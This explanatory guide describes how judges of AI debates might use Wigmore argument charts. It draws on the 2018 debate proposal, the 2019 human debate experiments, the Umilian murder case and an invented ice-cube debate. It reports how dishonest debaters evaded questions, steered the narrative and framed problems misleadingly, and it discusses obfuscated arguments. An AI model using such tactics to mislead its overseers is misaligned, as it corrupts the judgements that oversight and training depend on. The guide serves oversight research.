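# Argument charts for people who judge AI debates

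## AI debates, the judge's problem and what a chart offers

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides between them. The judge is normally a person who knows less about the question than the debaters do. Researchers study AI debate as one answer to the problem of scalable oversight, which is how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can no longer check unaided. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, still counts debate among the primary approaches to that problem.

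AI debates often produce a lot of text, which the judge has to work through. One possible aid is an argument map, a diagram that shows claims as points and the support or objection between them as lines. Lawyers have had a version for bodies of evidence, the Wigmore chart, since 1913. Nobody appears to have published a trial of Wigmore charts with judges of AI debates, so the case for and against them has to draw on evidence from courtrooms, classrooms and experiments with other kinds of argument map.

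### The proposal of 2018

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from a limit on training AI systems by human feedback. A person can train a system on tasks they can demonstrate, or on tasks they can't do but can easily recognise when done, such as a robot's backflip. But some answers have flaws too subtle for the person to see. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong, so the first system needs a chance to reply, the second a chance to answer the reply, and so on until the judge has heard enough to decide.

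Both debaters see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss. The rules don't require either debater to lie, and both may choose the same answer. For experiments, though, Irving and colleagues assign one side to be honest and the other to lie, to test whether honesty wins.

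Debate is mainly a way to train AI systems. The systems practise against copies of themselves, with the judge's verdicts as the reward, and can afterwards answer questions without a debate. A judge who falls for misleading arguments would therefore cause more harm than a few wrong verdicts, because training would reward systems for making such arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows that the case for a system's safety could depend on the judging, since one of the four claims in its argument is that good performance in the debate game implies a mostly honest system.

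Irving and colleagues' proposal that a weak judge can supervise stronger systems through debate rests on the hypothesis that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example, two debaters answer a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge never sees the full tree of considerations (beaches, summer temperatures, the fact that it is February) and follows only one path through it. If both debaters are strong, each has steered towards the point where the other is weakest, so the single path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can learn which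 of two experts is probably better by watching them play and reading the final score.

Counting prime numbers shows the narrowing more exactly. Alice states how many primes there are below some large number and how many are below half of it. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the two halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half and Bob picks again, until a single number is left. For a range of a billion numbers, this takes about thirty splits. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether the last number is prime.

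Irving and colleagues made the idea precise by replacing the human judge with a computer program limited to polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Such a program can settle the problems in the class NP by checking an answer and supporting evidence from a single system. With two perfect debaters, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The researchers present this as an analogy. Their one experiment also involved no people. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When two debaters, one of them lying, committed to their answers and then chose the pixels, it chose the true answer 88.9% of the time.

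In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. That is enough in theory, but they suspected that real people limited in this way would make more mistakes. They also noted that many questions require weighing several lines of evidence together, whereas a debate follows only one. They suggested that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other attack any part of the summary. This works when the considerations simply add up, but may not otherwise.

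### What happened when people debated in 2019

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debate with people in every role, using human experts in place of the AI systems. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues reported in *Writeup* (2020) that one debater defended the correct answer honestly and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that require a careful grasp of concepts but little calculation. One question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts.

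At first the debates were free text, with debaters alternating statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to crowdworkers and compare their accuracy with that of judges who had read nothing and judges who had read one explanation, which might favour the right or the wrong answer. The crowdworkers tended to rush, so the team brought in better judges and let them interact with the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even with very able and motivated judges who spent about an hour.

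The target was for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team deliberately set a high standard because the theory predicts that honesty has a systematic advantage, and they wanted to see that advantage clearly rather than look for a small statistical edge.

Much of the trouble was that the dishonest debater could evade questions by ignoring them, pretending to misunderstand them or complaining that they were too vague to answer. This made it hard for the honest debater, who is supposed to find the flaw in the argument, to keep the discussion on it. In one exchange about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether uneven density would change the result. The other debater asked what that meant and added a new question. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections and questions had been answered.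 Debates often became repetitive, with each side restating its most persuasive point in slightly different words.

Dishonest debaters also tended to take over what Barnes and colleagues call the "narrative flow" and steer it away from the weak parts of their case. Sometimes they did this by breaking the problem down in a misleading way, then making true claims that led to the wrong answer within that framework. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack such a case than when they had presented a constructive argument first.

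These are observations by the people running the debates. The team gave up statistical comparisons early to find and fix failures faster, and its account doesn't show how often each trick succeeded. It responded to the tricks by adopting a structured format in which each round takes up one disputed claim from the round before. Other problems followed, including obfuscated arguments, which are flawed arguments so large that neither debater can find the flaw. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) still cites the OpenAI studies for the weaknesses they exposed, and its *Cognitive Science* research agenda asks for new tests of debate with human participants. Results since then have been more encouraging, though modest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.61% after it.

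### What an argument map records

Part of what defeated the judges in 2019 looks like a problem of bookkeeping, and bookkeeping is what an argument map is for. Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, describe mapping as a way of diagramming the logical structure of an argument. The ice cube will do as an example. An invented debate about it, in which the honest side holds (correctly) that the level stays the same, might come down to five propositions:

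1. The water level after the ice melts is the same as before.
2. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water.
3. Melting does not change the weight of the ice.
4. The air escapes during melting, so the ice sinks lower, pushes aside more water and raises the level.
5. The air weighs almost nothing, so losing it hardly changes how much water the ice pushes aside.

Proposition 1 is at the top of the chart. Lines from propositions 2 and 3 join before they reach it, because neither proves 1 without the other. Proposition 4 is off to one side, with a line marked as an objection running to 1. Proposition 5 is below 4, with an objection line running to 4.

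A transcript would contain the same five propositions in the order the debaters stated them. Proposition 5 might come six turns after 4, in the middle of a paragraph about something else. The debater who made 4 might then repeat it twice in new words, and a tired judge could mistake it for a new point. On the map, 4 appears once however often the debater repeats it, and the line from 5 shows that the other side has replied. Without 5, it would be a standing objection, meaning one that the other side has neither answered nor conceded.

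The map also shows what the result depends on. If the judge crosses out 2, then 3 no longer supports anything, and without 5 the whole question depends on 4. A judge with ten minutes can use this to decide what to check. Davies and colleagues value maps in teaching for a similar reason. They point out that a map shows which premises have further reasoning behind them and lets a student evaluate one inferential step at a time.

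The chart does not show whether 5 is a good reply. To decide that, the judge still needs to know, or find out, how little air weighs. Mapping software does not help because, as Davies and colleagues note, it does not itself analyse the text of an argument. A map can also contain vague wording, just as a transcript can. In the 2019 debates, "the displacement of the iceberg" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice with the air inside it, and a dishonest debater switched between the two meanings as convenient. A faithful map of a badly divided problem would be worse still, because it would present the wrong division neatly, and the statement in every box would be true.

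The ideal debate of 2018 leaves little to map, because the debaters follow a single line of argument to one claim that the judge can check. A commenter on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), a former competitive debater who now works on AI debate, says that the theory treats debate as a way to explore trees of argument that are often too large to list in full. A map drawn from a transcript can cover only the branches that the debaters mentioned. It is therefore probably most useful when the debate doesn't narrow to one claim, either because the debaters wander, as in 2019, or because the answer depends on many pieces of evidence at once.

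Research arguments are often of the latter kind. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), co-written by Irving, warns that AI safety research is full of tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement errs systematically. The paper's forum version adds that debate may not fix this, because there is no good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence.

Wigmore (1863–1943), an American law professor and dean at Northwestern University, designed his chart for a similar problem. According to Goodwin (2000), in *Wigmore's Chart Method*, evidence law was mostly about what to keep out of court, and Wigmore wanted an equally systematic method for reasoning about what got in. He called this a "mixed mass of evidence" (quoted in Leclerc, Vergès and Vial, 2022, *Turning a graphical method of evidential reasoning into an operational tool*). A trial resembles an AI debate because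 two opposed sides argue in front of somebody who has to decide and who often lacks the witnesses' expertise.

### Following, judging and explaining

An argument chart could help a judge follow the debate, pick the right answer or explain the verdict, and evidence that it helps with one of these is not evidence that it helps with the others. A judge has followed a debate if they can say afterwards what each side claimed, what supports what and which objections still stand. Explaining the verdict means giving reasons in enough detail that another person could find the step they disagree with.

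Somebody who knows no physics could follow the ice-cube map perfectly and still side with proposition 4 because it sounds right. Irving and colleagues worried about this problem, called belief bias, in which people judge an argument by what they already believe and not by its logic. A verdict can also be right by luck, since a judge who tosses a coin to choose between two answers will be right half the time. A wrong verdict can also come with a clear explanation.

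The 90% target was for how well judges decide, whereas the complaint about lost objections was about how well they follow the debate. Judges who follow better will probably judge better in many debates, but a judge who closely follows an argument built on a misleading framework, like those of 2019, arrives at the wrong answer. Little research on debate has addressed the connection between following and judging. Zaman (2025), in *Can we trust the judge*, observes that experiments had recorded only whether the judge's decision was correct, and proposes also recording the judge's response to each subclaim and their confidence. These data could show whether a judge who decided wrongly had failed to follow the argument or had followed it and still reached the wrong answer.

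Wigmore promised mainly that a chart would help people follow and explain reasoning. In a passage that Goodwin quotes, he wrote that the chart "need not show us what our belief ought to be", because no system of logic yet provided the laws that would settle it. A chart could set out in one place how a person actually reasoned from each piece of evidence to the conclusion. He also hoped that this would bring people closer to correct beliefs.

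In AI debate, an explanation of the judge's verdict may be useful even if accuracy does not improve. Suppose two judges disagree about the ice cube. A researcher who sees only their verdicts learns only that one of them is wrong. If each judge has marked a map, the researcher can see whether they disagreed about the weight of the air or the rule about floating objects, and can ask an expert about that point. This works only if the marks record how the judges actually decided. A judge who decides first and fills in the map afterwards may produce an orderly justification for a choice made on other grounds.

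## How to draw a Wigmore chart

Wigmore's method is meant to record a belief as it forms, not to justify it afterwards. In the 1913 article that introduced the chart, quoted in *Les Demoiselles d'Evanston* (Hay, 2008), he describes setting down "the separate units of actual belief" one at a time until a belief about the final fact emerges. He worried that people forget or neglect some of the evidence because it reaches them at different times, so he wanted all of it in view at once. He advised drawing the chart with a sharp pencil on an oblong sheet of unruled paper, using right-angled lines.

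The method produces a key list and a chart. The key list is a numbered list of propositions that covers the evidence, the conclusion and everything in between. In the chart, each number appears inside a shape, and lines show which propositions bear on which.

### Wigmore's symbols and the Umilian case

One of Wigmore's examples was Commonwealth v. Umilian, a Massachusetts murder case. Franciszek Umilian and Casimer Jedrusik were labourers on the same farm. Jedrusik disappeared on 31 December 1899, and his body turned up in an unused well the following April. A jury convicted Umilian. Knowlton (1901) wrote in *Commonwealth vs. Franciszek Umilian* that the only question on appeal was whether there was any evidence to warrant the verdict.

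Some of that evidence concerned motive. In November a priest had refused to marry Umilian because a letter signed with a false name accused him of having a wife and children in the old country. According to the court's opinion (*177 Mass. 582*, 1901), Jedrusik had written the letter and its contents appeared to be untrue. The wedding went ahead, but there was evidence that Umilian was very angry and made strong threats. The court upheld the conviction.

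Goodwin reproduces the branch of Wigmore's chart that deals with the motive. Here is its key list, shortened and without the entries for witnesses:

| No. | Proposition | Shape and place |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Umilian felt a revengeful, murderous emotion towards Jedrusik | Circle at the top of the branch |
| 9 | Jedrusik had falsely accused him of intending bigamy and tried to prevent his marriage, which would stir up such an emotion | Circle below 8 |
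| 10 | The priest received a letter saying that Umilian already had a family | Circle below 9 |
| 12 | Jedrusik wrote the letter under a false name | Circle below 9 |
| 14 | The priest told Umilian about the letter and refused to marry him, but later relented | Circle below 9 |
| 16 | The letter was untrue | Circle below 9 |
| 18 | Since the marriage took place, Umilian would not have felt strongly vengeful | Triangle to the left |
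| 19 | Jedrusik was still in daily contact with him, so the wound must have rankled | Triangle to the right |
| 20 | The wife was still there, so jealousy between the men probably continued | Triangle to the right |
| 21 | Umilian made threats between the November refusal and 31 December | Circle below 8 |
| 23 | On 31 December Umilian told their employer that Jedrusik had stolen from him | Circle below 8 |
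| 25 | The theft charges do not appear to have been false, so they were not malicious | Triangle beside 23 |

The missing numbers are squares, which Wigmore used for testimony, meaning the fact that somebody said something under oath. Number 13, a square below 12, represents the witnesses who said that Jedrusik wrote the letter. Wigmore was working from a short appeal report and didn't know who they were, so he recorded only that they existed. He used circles for other claimed facts, usually ones inferred from the items below them. He used an infinity sign for things the court could see for itself and a paragraph sign for facts that a court accepts without proof.

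Each upward arrow is a step of reasoning. Witnesses say that Jedrusik wrote the letter (13), so he probably did (12). If so, he wronged Umilian (9), who therefore wanted revenge (8) and had a motive to kill. Any step could fail even if everything below it is true. Wigmore called such a chain a catenate inference. In *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, Schum (2013) credits him with showing how many steps a simple-looking inference can contain.

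The triangles are for arguments about whether a fact matters. Proposition 18 explains away the effect of Jedrusik's wrong to Umilian without disputing that it happened. Wigmore called this an explanation, and it goes to the left. Propositions 19 and 20 counter the explanation and so corroborate the original inference, so they go to the right. Evidence that somebody else wrote the letter would contradict proposition 12 directly, and for that Wigmore used a vertical arrow marked with a small circle. An opponent may also bring in new facts that support a rival account, such as an alibi.

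Wigmore then added marks for strength. While drawing, he would double an arrowhead to show an especially strong step or put a question mark beside a weak one. After reviewing the whole chart, he would draw a short stroke across a line if the step still seemed weak, or a cross on it if the step seemed strong. Inside the shapes, a dot meant belief, a small open circle meant disbelief, and a question mark meant doubt. Two dots or two circles meant greater confidence. Further marks showed which side had introduced a fact and which side it helped. Goodwin observes that Wigmore didn't use many of the assessment marks himself.

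### From the question to the theories of the case

Terence Anderson, David Schum and William Twining turned Wigmore's chart into a method that students can learn. In *The trial lawyer's standpoint* (2005), they present the chart as just a more rigorous addition to the devices that competent lawyers already use. *The Logic of Forensic Proof* (Roberts and Aitken, 2014), a guide for courts and expert witnesses, sets out their procedure in seven steps: settling the standpoint, stating the ultimate proposition, stating the main supporting propositions, choosing theories of the case, recording the evidence, drawing the chart with its key list, and revising. People go back and forth between the steps, especially the later ones.

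Roberts and Aitken also reduce the symbols to about ten. They keep the circles, squares and arrows, together with signs for explanation and corroboration, and they use G for a generalisation and A for an assumption. They drop all twenty-two of Wigmore's symbols for strength. (Leclerc and colleagues have made a simplified version of their own for French law.)

The standpoint is the role of the person drawing the chart, along with the stage of the inquiry, the evidence available and the purpose. A detective needs a chart that suggests where to look next, while an appeal court has a fixed record and a legal test to apply. Roberts and Aitken advise beginners to take the standpoint of a historian who asks what happened, because a historian can ignore the rules about what a court may hear. However, the resulting chart may be useless to somebody who has to apply those rules. In Umilian's case a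 historian would ask whether he killed Jedrusik, which is not what the appeal court had to decide. If two people keep disagreeing about whether an item is relevant, they have probably taken different standpoints. The judge of an AI debate has a fixed transcript, like the appeal court, but usually wants to know what is true, like the historian.

The ultimate proposition needs exact wording. "Umilian murdered Jedrusik", "the evidence proves beyond reasonable doubt that Umilian murdered Jedrusik" and "the jury properly convicted Umilian" sound alike, but one can be true while another is false. In Roberts and Aitken's example, a guilty man's confession is truthful but may have been obtained by torture, so the court should acquit him. A bare factual statement is easier to chart, while one that includes the standard of proof is closer to what a jury decides. Either works as long as it stays the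 same throughout. Otherwise, evidence for a different question ends up on the chart, such as complaints about the fairness of the trial on a chart about who killed Jedrusik.

The next step is to state the main supporting propositions. For first-degree murder, Schum lists four: the victim was killed, the defendant killed him, the defendant intended to, and he formed the intention beforehand. Each is necessary and together they are sufficient, which gives two tests for mistakes. If all the supporting propositions could be true and the ultimate proposition false, one is missing. If the ultimate proposition could be true and a supporting proposition false, that supporting proposition doesn't belong. A standard list saves time, but Roberts and Aitken would divide an entry when the other side has two separate ways to attack it, such as arguing that the death was an accident or that somebody else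 caused it.

Lawyers have an advantage at this step because the law lays down what the prosecution must prove. Schum knows of no other field with anything similar. Nothing in science, medicine or history dictates which few propositions would establish a conclusion, and the same is true of most questions in AI debates. Debaters can therefore argue about what belongs at the top of the chart, and one who persuades the judge to accept a convenient set of supporting propositions may have already won the debate.

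A theory of the case is a short statement of how one side says the facts lead to its conclusion. The prosecution's might be that Umilian, humiliated by the letter, killed Jedrusik on 31 December and hid the body in the well. The theory shows which evidence matters. Without one, people tend to list every proposition they can think of. Roberts and Aitken report that many new students do this and are soon overwhelmed. They quote Schum's calculation that *n* items of evidence form 2ⁿ − (*n* + 1) different groups of two or more, which is more than a million billion groups for fifty items.

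Anderson and colleagues recommend starting with the strongest theory for each side. Most criminal cases have only two or three serious theories, but Hatchett v. Commonwealth, a poisoning case that Wigmore also charted, has perhaps a dozen, with several possible killers and causes of death. Covering them all reduces the risk of missing the true one but leaves less time to examine each closely. A piece of evidence that seems important but fits none of the theories is a sign that one is missing.

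### Writing the key list

Recording the evidence means turning it into propositions. Each entry should make a single claim, so that a person can accept or reject the whole of it and so that a line running to it supports the whole of it. Wigmore often broke this rule, and Roberts and Aitken call him "curiously lax" about leaving chains of inference undivided. Proposition 19 is an example. A witness can swear that the two men met every day, but no witness can swear that the wound rankled. With both claims in one entry, the testimony seems to prove more than it does. It is better to write:

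- 19a. Jedrusik was in daily contact with Umilian after the wedding.
- 19b. This contact kept Umilian's resentment alive.

A judge can now accept 19a and doubt 19b. Wanting to answer "partly" is a general sign that an entry is compound. Testimony also needs two entries, one for what the witness said and one for the claim that it is true, because a witness can lie or be mistaken.

An inference can be divided into a very large number of steps. Roberts and Aitken give the example of one person asking the time and another replying "half-past one". They find a chain of eleven propositions between the reply and the conclusion that it was half-past one, including that the speaker was wearing a watch and that the watch was set correctly, and they don't consider the list complete. Goodwin's experience of teaching the method suggests leaving out any step that nobody would doubt, because each step on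 a chart overcomes some definite doubt.

Word choice also matters. "Killed" and "murdered" are different claims, and replacing one with the other in a summary settles a disputed point without argument. Even logically equivalent statements can affect readers differently.

The key list should also include the generalisations that the argument depends on, which are background beliefs about how the world works that people seldom state. For example, proposition 25 moves from the theft charges not appearing false to their not being malicious, which follows only if people who make true accusations don't make them out of malice. That generalisation is obviously doubtful once it is written down, since a man who hates a colleague may be delighted to report a real theft. Generalisations seem like common sense until somebody spells them out, which is why Roberts and Aitken recommend writing them down.

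Wigmore probably opposed recording generalisations in the chart. Schum says he recommended it, but Goodwin reads him as advising against it and quotes the passages. Wigmore thought lawyers in court argue directly from one fact to another, so adding a general rule would misrepresent what they had said. He also thought it would be useless, because the court would then have to decide whether to accept the rule and would be no closer to a conclusion. He made an exception for generalisations that had their own evidence, such as an expert's testimony that nobody could see clearly from a certain spot.

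Goodwin adds an example adapted from the Roman teacher Quintilian. A man has blood on his cloak, which suggests he was involved in a stabbing. The matching generalisation would be that people with bloody cloaks have usually been involved in stabbings. This is probably false, and nobody needs to believe it to find the blood suspicious. She would rather list the other ways the blood could have got there.

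Her example shows that a forced generalisation can make a reasonable step look foolish, but proposition 25 shows what people can miss when nobody writes one. It is sensible to write the generalisation wherever much depends on a step and people might disagree about it. If everyone accepts the step but no one would accept the generalisation, either the wording is wrong or the step rests on ruling out other explanations.

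### Drawing and revising the chart

The person drawing the chart works from the top and the bottom towards the middle. The ultimate proposition and its main supports, at the top, come from analysing the question, and the squares at the bottom come from the evidence. Joining the two is the difficult part. Trying to place a proposition often shows that its wording is wrong or that a step is missing, so the person revises the key list while drawing the chart.

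When several propositions support another, their lines can be joined or kept separate. As on the ice-cube map, joined lines are for propositions that support the conclusion only in combination. In the Umilian branch, the letter's falsity (16) and Jedrusik's authorship (12) should be joined, because a false letter from a stranger would give Umilian no grievance against Jedrusik. The threats (21) get their own line because they are separate evidence of Umilian's feelings. Crossing out one proposition tests the choice. If the others still lend some support without it, their lines should not have been joined. Wigmore's own notation helps little with this choice because, by Goodwin's account, he treated all premises that share a conclusion as joined.

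Roberts and Aitken suggest reading the finished chart in both directions. Each line should make sense as "therefore" when read upwards and as "because" when read downwards. A line that makes sense only as "and then" is part of a story and doesn't prove anything. Every chain should also end at the bottom in testimony, something the judge can see, an accepted fact, a generalisation or a marked assumption, because a circle with nothing beneath it is a claim without evidence.

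Wigmore wanted a chart to include all the evidence in a case. The argument for this is that an omitted item may turn out to matter, and that one witness may support several branches which look independent when drawn separately. But complete charts get large. Goodwin received one with 613 propositions, and another teacher's student produced one 37 feet long. Roberts and Aitken say that twenty or thirty propositions can be enough to make real progress, but that a reasonably full analysis of a decided case may need 250 to 300. They suggest drawing the top levels on a master chart and the details on separate charts.

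They also see no need to chart a whole case when only part of it is difficult. For example, in the trial of Sacco and Vanzetti, two anarchists whom a Massachusetts jury convicted of murder in 1921, the prosecution had to prove that a payroll guard was killed, that this happened during a robbery, and that Sacco shot him with Vanzetti's help. The defence contested only the last point, so only that point needed a chart. Even so, Schum and the statistician Jay Kadane charted 395 items of evidence from the trial and afterwards. They judged that 231 of these were ancillary, meaning that they bore on the strength of other evidence and not directly on what the prosecution had to prove.

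It usually makes sense to chart only the disputed part and enter the rest as assumptions, marked A. That choice was wrong if the argument keeps returning to something marked A, or if a reply on the chart depends on a fact the chart leaves out. A full chart is worth drawing when nobody yet knows what the real dispute is.

Revision is a separate step because people are tired by then and inclined to leave things as they are. Every number on the chart must match an entry in the key list, and a proposition that appears twice must keep its number. This is also the time to check whether each main supporting proposition has enough beneath it. People will always see new connections when they reread a chart, and Roberts and Aitken quote one user's warning that revision can become "a form of compulsive behaviour". They advise stopping when the person no longer learns anything useful from further changes.

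### Strength and objections

Goodwin considers the sideways lines the most original part of Wigmore's design. People can assess an argument by inspecting its parts. They can also see which objections it survives, much as they judge an arm's strength by what it can lift and not by dissecting it. She argues that a Wigmore chart lets readers see how well an argument survives objections.

In the example of the cloak, somebody might object that the man had sacrificed a chicken. The reply is that he hadn't, and a neighbour testifies that he is an atheist who never makes sacrifices. Somebody might also object that he had a nosebleed, and the reply is that a doctor examined his nose and found it sound. On the chart, each objection is a triangle on the left and each reply is a triangle on the right. A left-hand triangle with nothing opposite it is an unanswered objection. In the Umilian branch, propositions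 19 and 20 answer 18, the objection to the inference from the letter. Nothing answers 25, so the inference from the theft charges to a murderous emotion is still open to attack.

Roberts and Aitken argue that a chart shows only the structure of the reasoning, not its strength. Much of their view holds for the Umilian branch. The chart shows that there is a reply to 18, but not whether the reply is any good, since a newly married man might have got over the letter despite seeing Jedrusik every day. The number of objections also depends on who thought of them, and Goodwin admits that there are always more doubts to raise, down to conspiracies and Martians. Her argument still holds in a narrower form that is useful to a judge, because the chart shows where the standing objections are. In an AI debate the opposing debater supplies objections, so the list doesn't depend on the judge's imagination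 alone.

Goodwin found that the method works less well when one rival theory explains all the evidence. Suppose the defence says that another man committed the crime and framed the accused. On this theory, every witness against the accused is part of the plot, so the chart has to show the plot beside every piece of testimony. This clutters the chart, and a reader can no longer check a step by looking to its left and right. A debater who has one explanation for everything on the other side would cause the same problem.

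Wigmore insisted that a chart records what somebody believes, not what they ought to believe. He doubted that logic would ever close this gap, because past events can't be verified scientifically, a strictly logical procedure would take too long for a trial, and logicians had so far done nothing practical about mixed bodies of evidence. Goodwin points out that he nevertheless thought a chart of a person's actual reasoning also showed the correct way to decide, which assumes that the reasoning is mostly sound. That assumption is in doubt when the judge of an AI debate knows less than the debaters.

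Two judges can therefore draw careful charts of the same evidence and reach opposite verdicts. Roberts and Aitken quote a remark by Tillers and Schum, who helped to revive Wigmore's work in the 1980s, that a science of proof is "more like a map of the mind than a map of the world". This makes the marks for belief harder to give up than Roberts and Aitken suggest, because without them the chart can't show how a judge got from the evidence to the verdict. Roberts and Aitken fear that a passing impression, once drawn, will look fixed and distort the rest of the analysis, so as a compromise they let people add the marks to a finished chart. Schum goes further and attaches probabilities to the links.

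### Toulmin's scheme and plain trees

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin published a different scheme in 1958. It sets out a claim, the facts offered for it and a warrant, which is the general rule that connects them. For Umilian, the claim would be that he wanted revenge, the fact would be the false letter, and the warrant would be that people resent those who try to wreck their marriages with lies. There is a place for an exception too, such as the wedding having gone ahead. Toulmin therefore makes people state the generalisation, which Wigmore didn't. But Goodwin notes that his diagram has room for objections and none for replies, so 19 and 20 would have nowhere to go. (Notations for safety cases, which argue that a system is safe enough to use, have their own conventions.)

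A plain tree of reasons and objections, like the map of the ice-cube debate, is easy to learn and can hold any number of replies. It would show 18 as an objection and 19 as an objection to 18. But it doesn't distinguish sworn testimony from inference, and it may not show whether an objection denies a fact or accepts the fact and explains it away. This second distinction affects what a judge should check. If the defence denies that Jedrusik wrote the letter, the judge should check the evidence of authorship, but that evidence is irrelevant if the defence says instead that the wedding ended the quarrel.

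A plain tree is enough for many short arguments. Goodwin would simplify Wigmore's notation by dropping the belief marks and the signs that show which side introduced what, while keeping the squares for evidence and the sideways triangles. A plain tree lacks these squares and triangles, and they seem to be the features a judge with a long, contested transcript is most likely to need.

Wigmore's chart also leaves out time. Tillers and Schum consider this one of its substantial limitations because the evidence and issues in a real case change as it proceeds. They also change during an AI debate. If a debater abandons a claim under questioning and revives it three turns later, the chart will look the same as if the debater had defended the claim throughout, unless the person drawing it adds turn numbers to the key list.

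## How to chart a debate transcript

A judge who charts an AI debate must record who made each claim and when, which Wigmore's charts leave out, and should finish by identifying a claim worth checking. Most of the eight steps come from the legal method. The rest adapt it to AI debate, drawing on competitive debating and on the failures of 2019. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure with judges.

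| Step | What the judge does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes the question as one statement to accept or reject | Law |
| 2 | Numbers the statements in the transcript and notes the speaker and turn | Law for the numbers; the turns are an adaptation |
| 3 | Splits any statement that makes more than one claim | Law |
| 4 | Labels each entry as a claim, checkable evidence, a generalisation, an objection or an answer, and notes any concession | Law, except for concessions |
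| 5 | Draws the lines of support and objection | Law |
| 6 | Marks the standing objections | Adaptation of the gaps on Wigmore's chart |
| 7 | Finds the claim on which the result turns | Adaptation |
| 8 | Checks that claim at its source | Adaptation |

Lawyers also choose theories of the case before they record the evidence. The judge of a debate can usually skip this because the debaters' opening statements are the theories. Jurors are not allowed to take step 8, since they must decide on the evidence the two sides present and may not look things up. The judge of an AI debate may consult a textbook unless the rules of the debate forbid it.

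### The key list for the ice debate

The question about floating ice with an air bubble inside is small enough to chart in full. Suppose the ice weighs 100 g, the bubble holds 20 cubic centimetres (cm³) of air, and two debaters, Alice and Bob, take three turns each. The debate is invented, but Bob's main argument comes from the 2019 experiments.

Alice says first that the water level stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and melting doesn't change that weight. Bob says that the level rises, because the ice sinks lower when the air escapes and its displacement increases. Alice replies in turn 3 that the air weighs only about 0.02 g, so losing it can hardly matter. Bob answers that a float with a hole in it sinks, and that there is plainly more ice under the water once the air has gone. In turn 5 Alice agrees that there is more ice under the water, but points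 out that the air there had been pushing water aside too. Bob ends by saying that Alice has admitted that the displacement increases.

A hurried judge could easily side with Bob, who has the last word and seems to have won a concession. The key list looks like this:

| No. | Proposition | Speaker and turn | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The water level is the same after the ice melts as before | Alice, 1 | Ultimate proposition |
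| 2 | The floating ice pushes aside 100 cm³ of water, with or without the air | Alice, 1 | Claim |
| 3 | Once melted, the ice takes up 100 cm³ as water | Alice, 1 | Claim |
| 4 | A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water | Alice, 1 | Generalisation |
| 5 | The ice and the water around it are both fresh | Nobody | Assumption |
| 6 | The air escapes as the ice melts | Bob, 2 | Claim |
| 7 | The ice sinks lower once the air has gone | Bob, 2 | Claim |
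| 8 | The volume of ice below the waterline increases | Bob, 2 and 4 | Claim; Alice concedes it in turn 5 |
| 9 | The total volume of water pushed aside increases | Bob, 2 and 6 | Objection to 1 |
| 10 | A float with a hole in it sinks | Bob, 4 | Generalisation |
| 11 | The trapped air weighs about 0.02 g | Alice, 3 | Checkable evidence; answer to 9 |
| 12 | The air below the waterline had been pushing water aside and no longer does | Alice, 5 | Answer to the step from 8 to 9 |

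Proposition 1 is one of three possible answers, since the level could also fall. Rejecting it doesn't prove Bob right, which is easy to forget in a debate because one of the two debaters has to win. To assess Bob's answer, the judge would need a second chart with that answer at the top.

Neither debater stated proposition 5, but Alice's figures depend on it. Sea water is denser than fresh water, so 100 g of ice would displace only about 98 cm³ of it. The ice would then melt into about 100 cm³ of fresh water, and the level would rise slightly, though not for the reason Bob gave.

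Some entries have two labels. Proposition 11, for example, is both evidence that the judge can check and an answer to Bob. A concession adds no new proposition, so it belongs in a note beside the exact entry that the debater conceded. Yoshimi, a philosopher who helped to map the published debate about whether computers can think, leaves concessions off his maps. He explains in *Mapping the Structure of Debate* (2004) that they matter in a live exchange but don't correspond to new arguments. The judge of the ice debate has to record them, because Bob's last turn relies entirely on what Alice conceded.

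### Two meanings of "displacement"

Bob's sentence in turn 2 about displacement became two entries, 8 and 9. He could mean the amount of ice under the water, or he could mean the amount of water that the ice and the air push aside together. Ice is less dense than water, so 100 g of it takes up about 109 cm³. If the bubble starts out entirely below the waterline, and water fills the hole when the air escapes, the volumes are as follows:

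| Below the waterline | Before the air escapes | After the air escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 80 cm³ | 100 cm³ |
| Air | 20 cm³ | 0 cm³ |
| Total | 100 cm³ | 100 cm³ |

Proposition 8 is therefore true. There is more ice under the water, and the ice floats lower. But the water level depends on the total, which doesn't change, so Proposition 8 is irrelevant. Proposition 9 would be relevant, but it is false.

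If the judge had written a single entry, "the displacement increases", Alice's concession would have covered both meanings and Bob would have won the point. With separate entries, the concession applies only to entry 8. Bob's last turn then adds only the claim that Alice conceded entry 9, and the transcript shows that she didn't.

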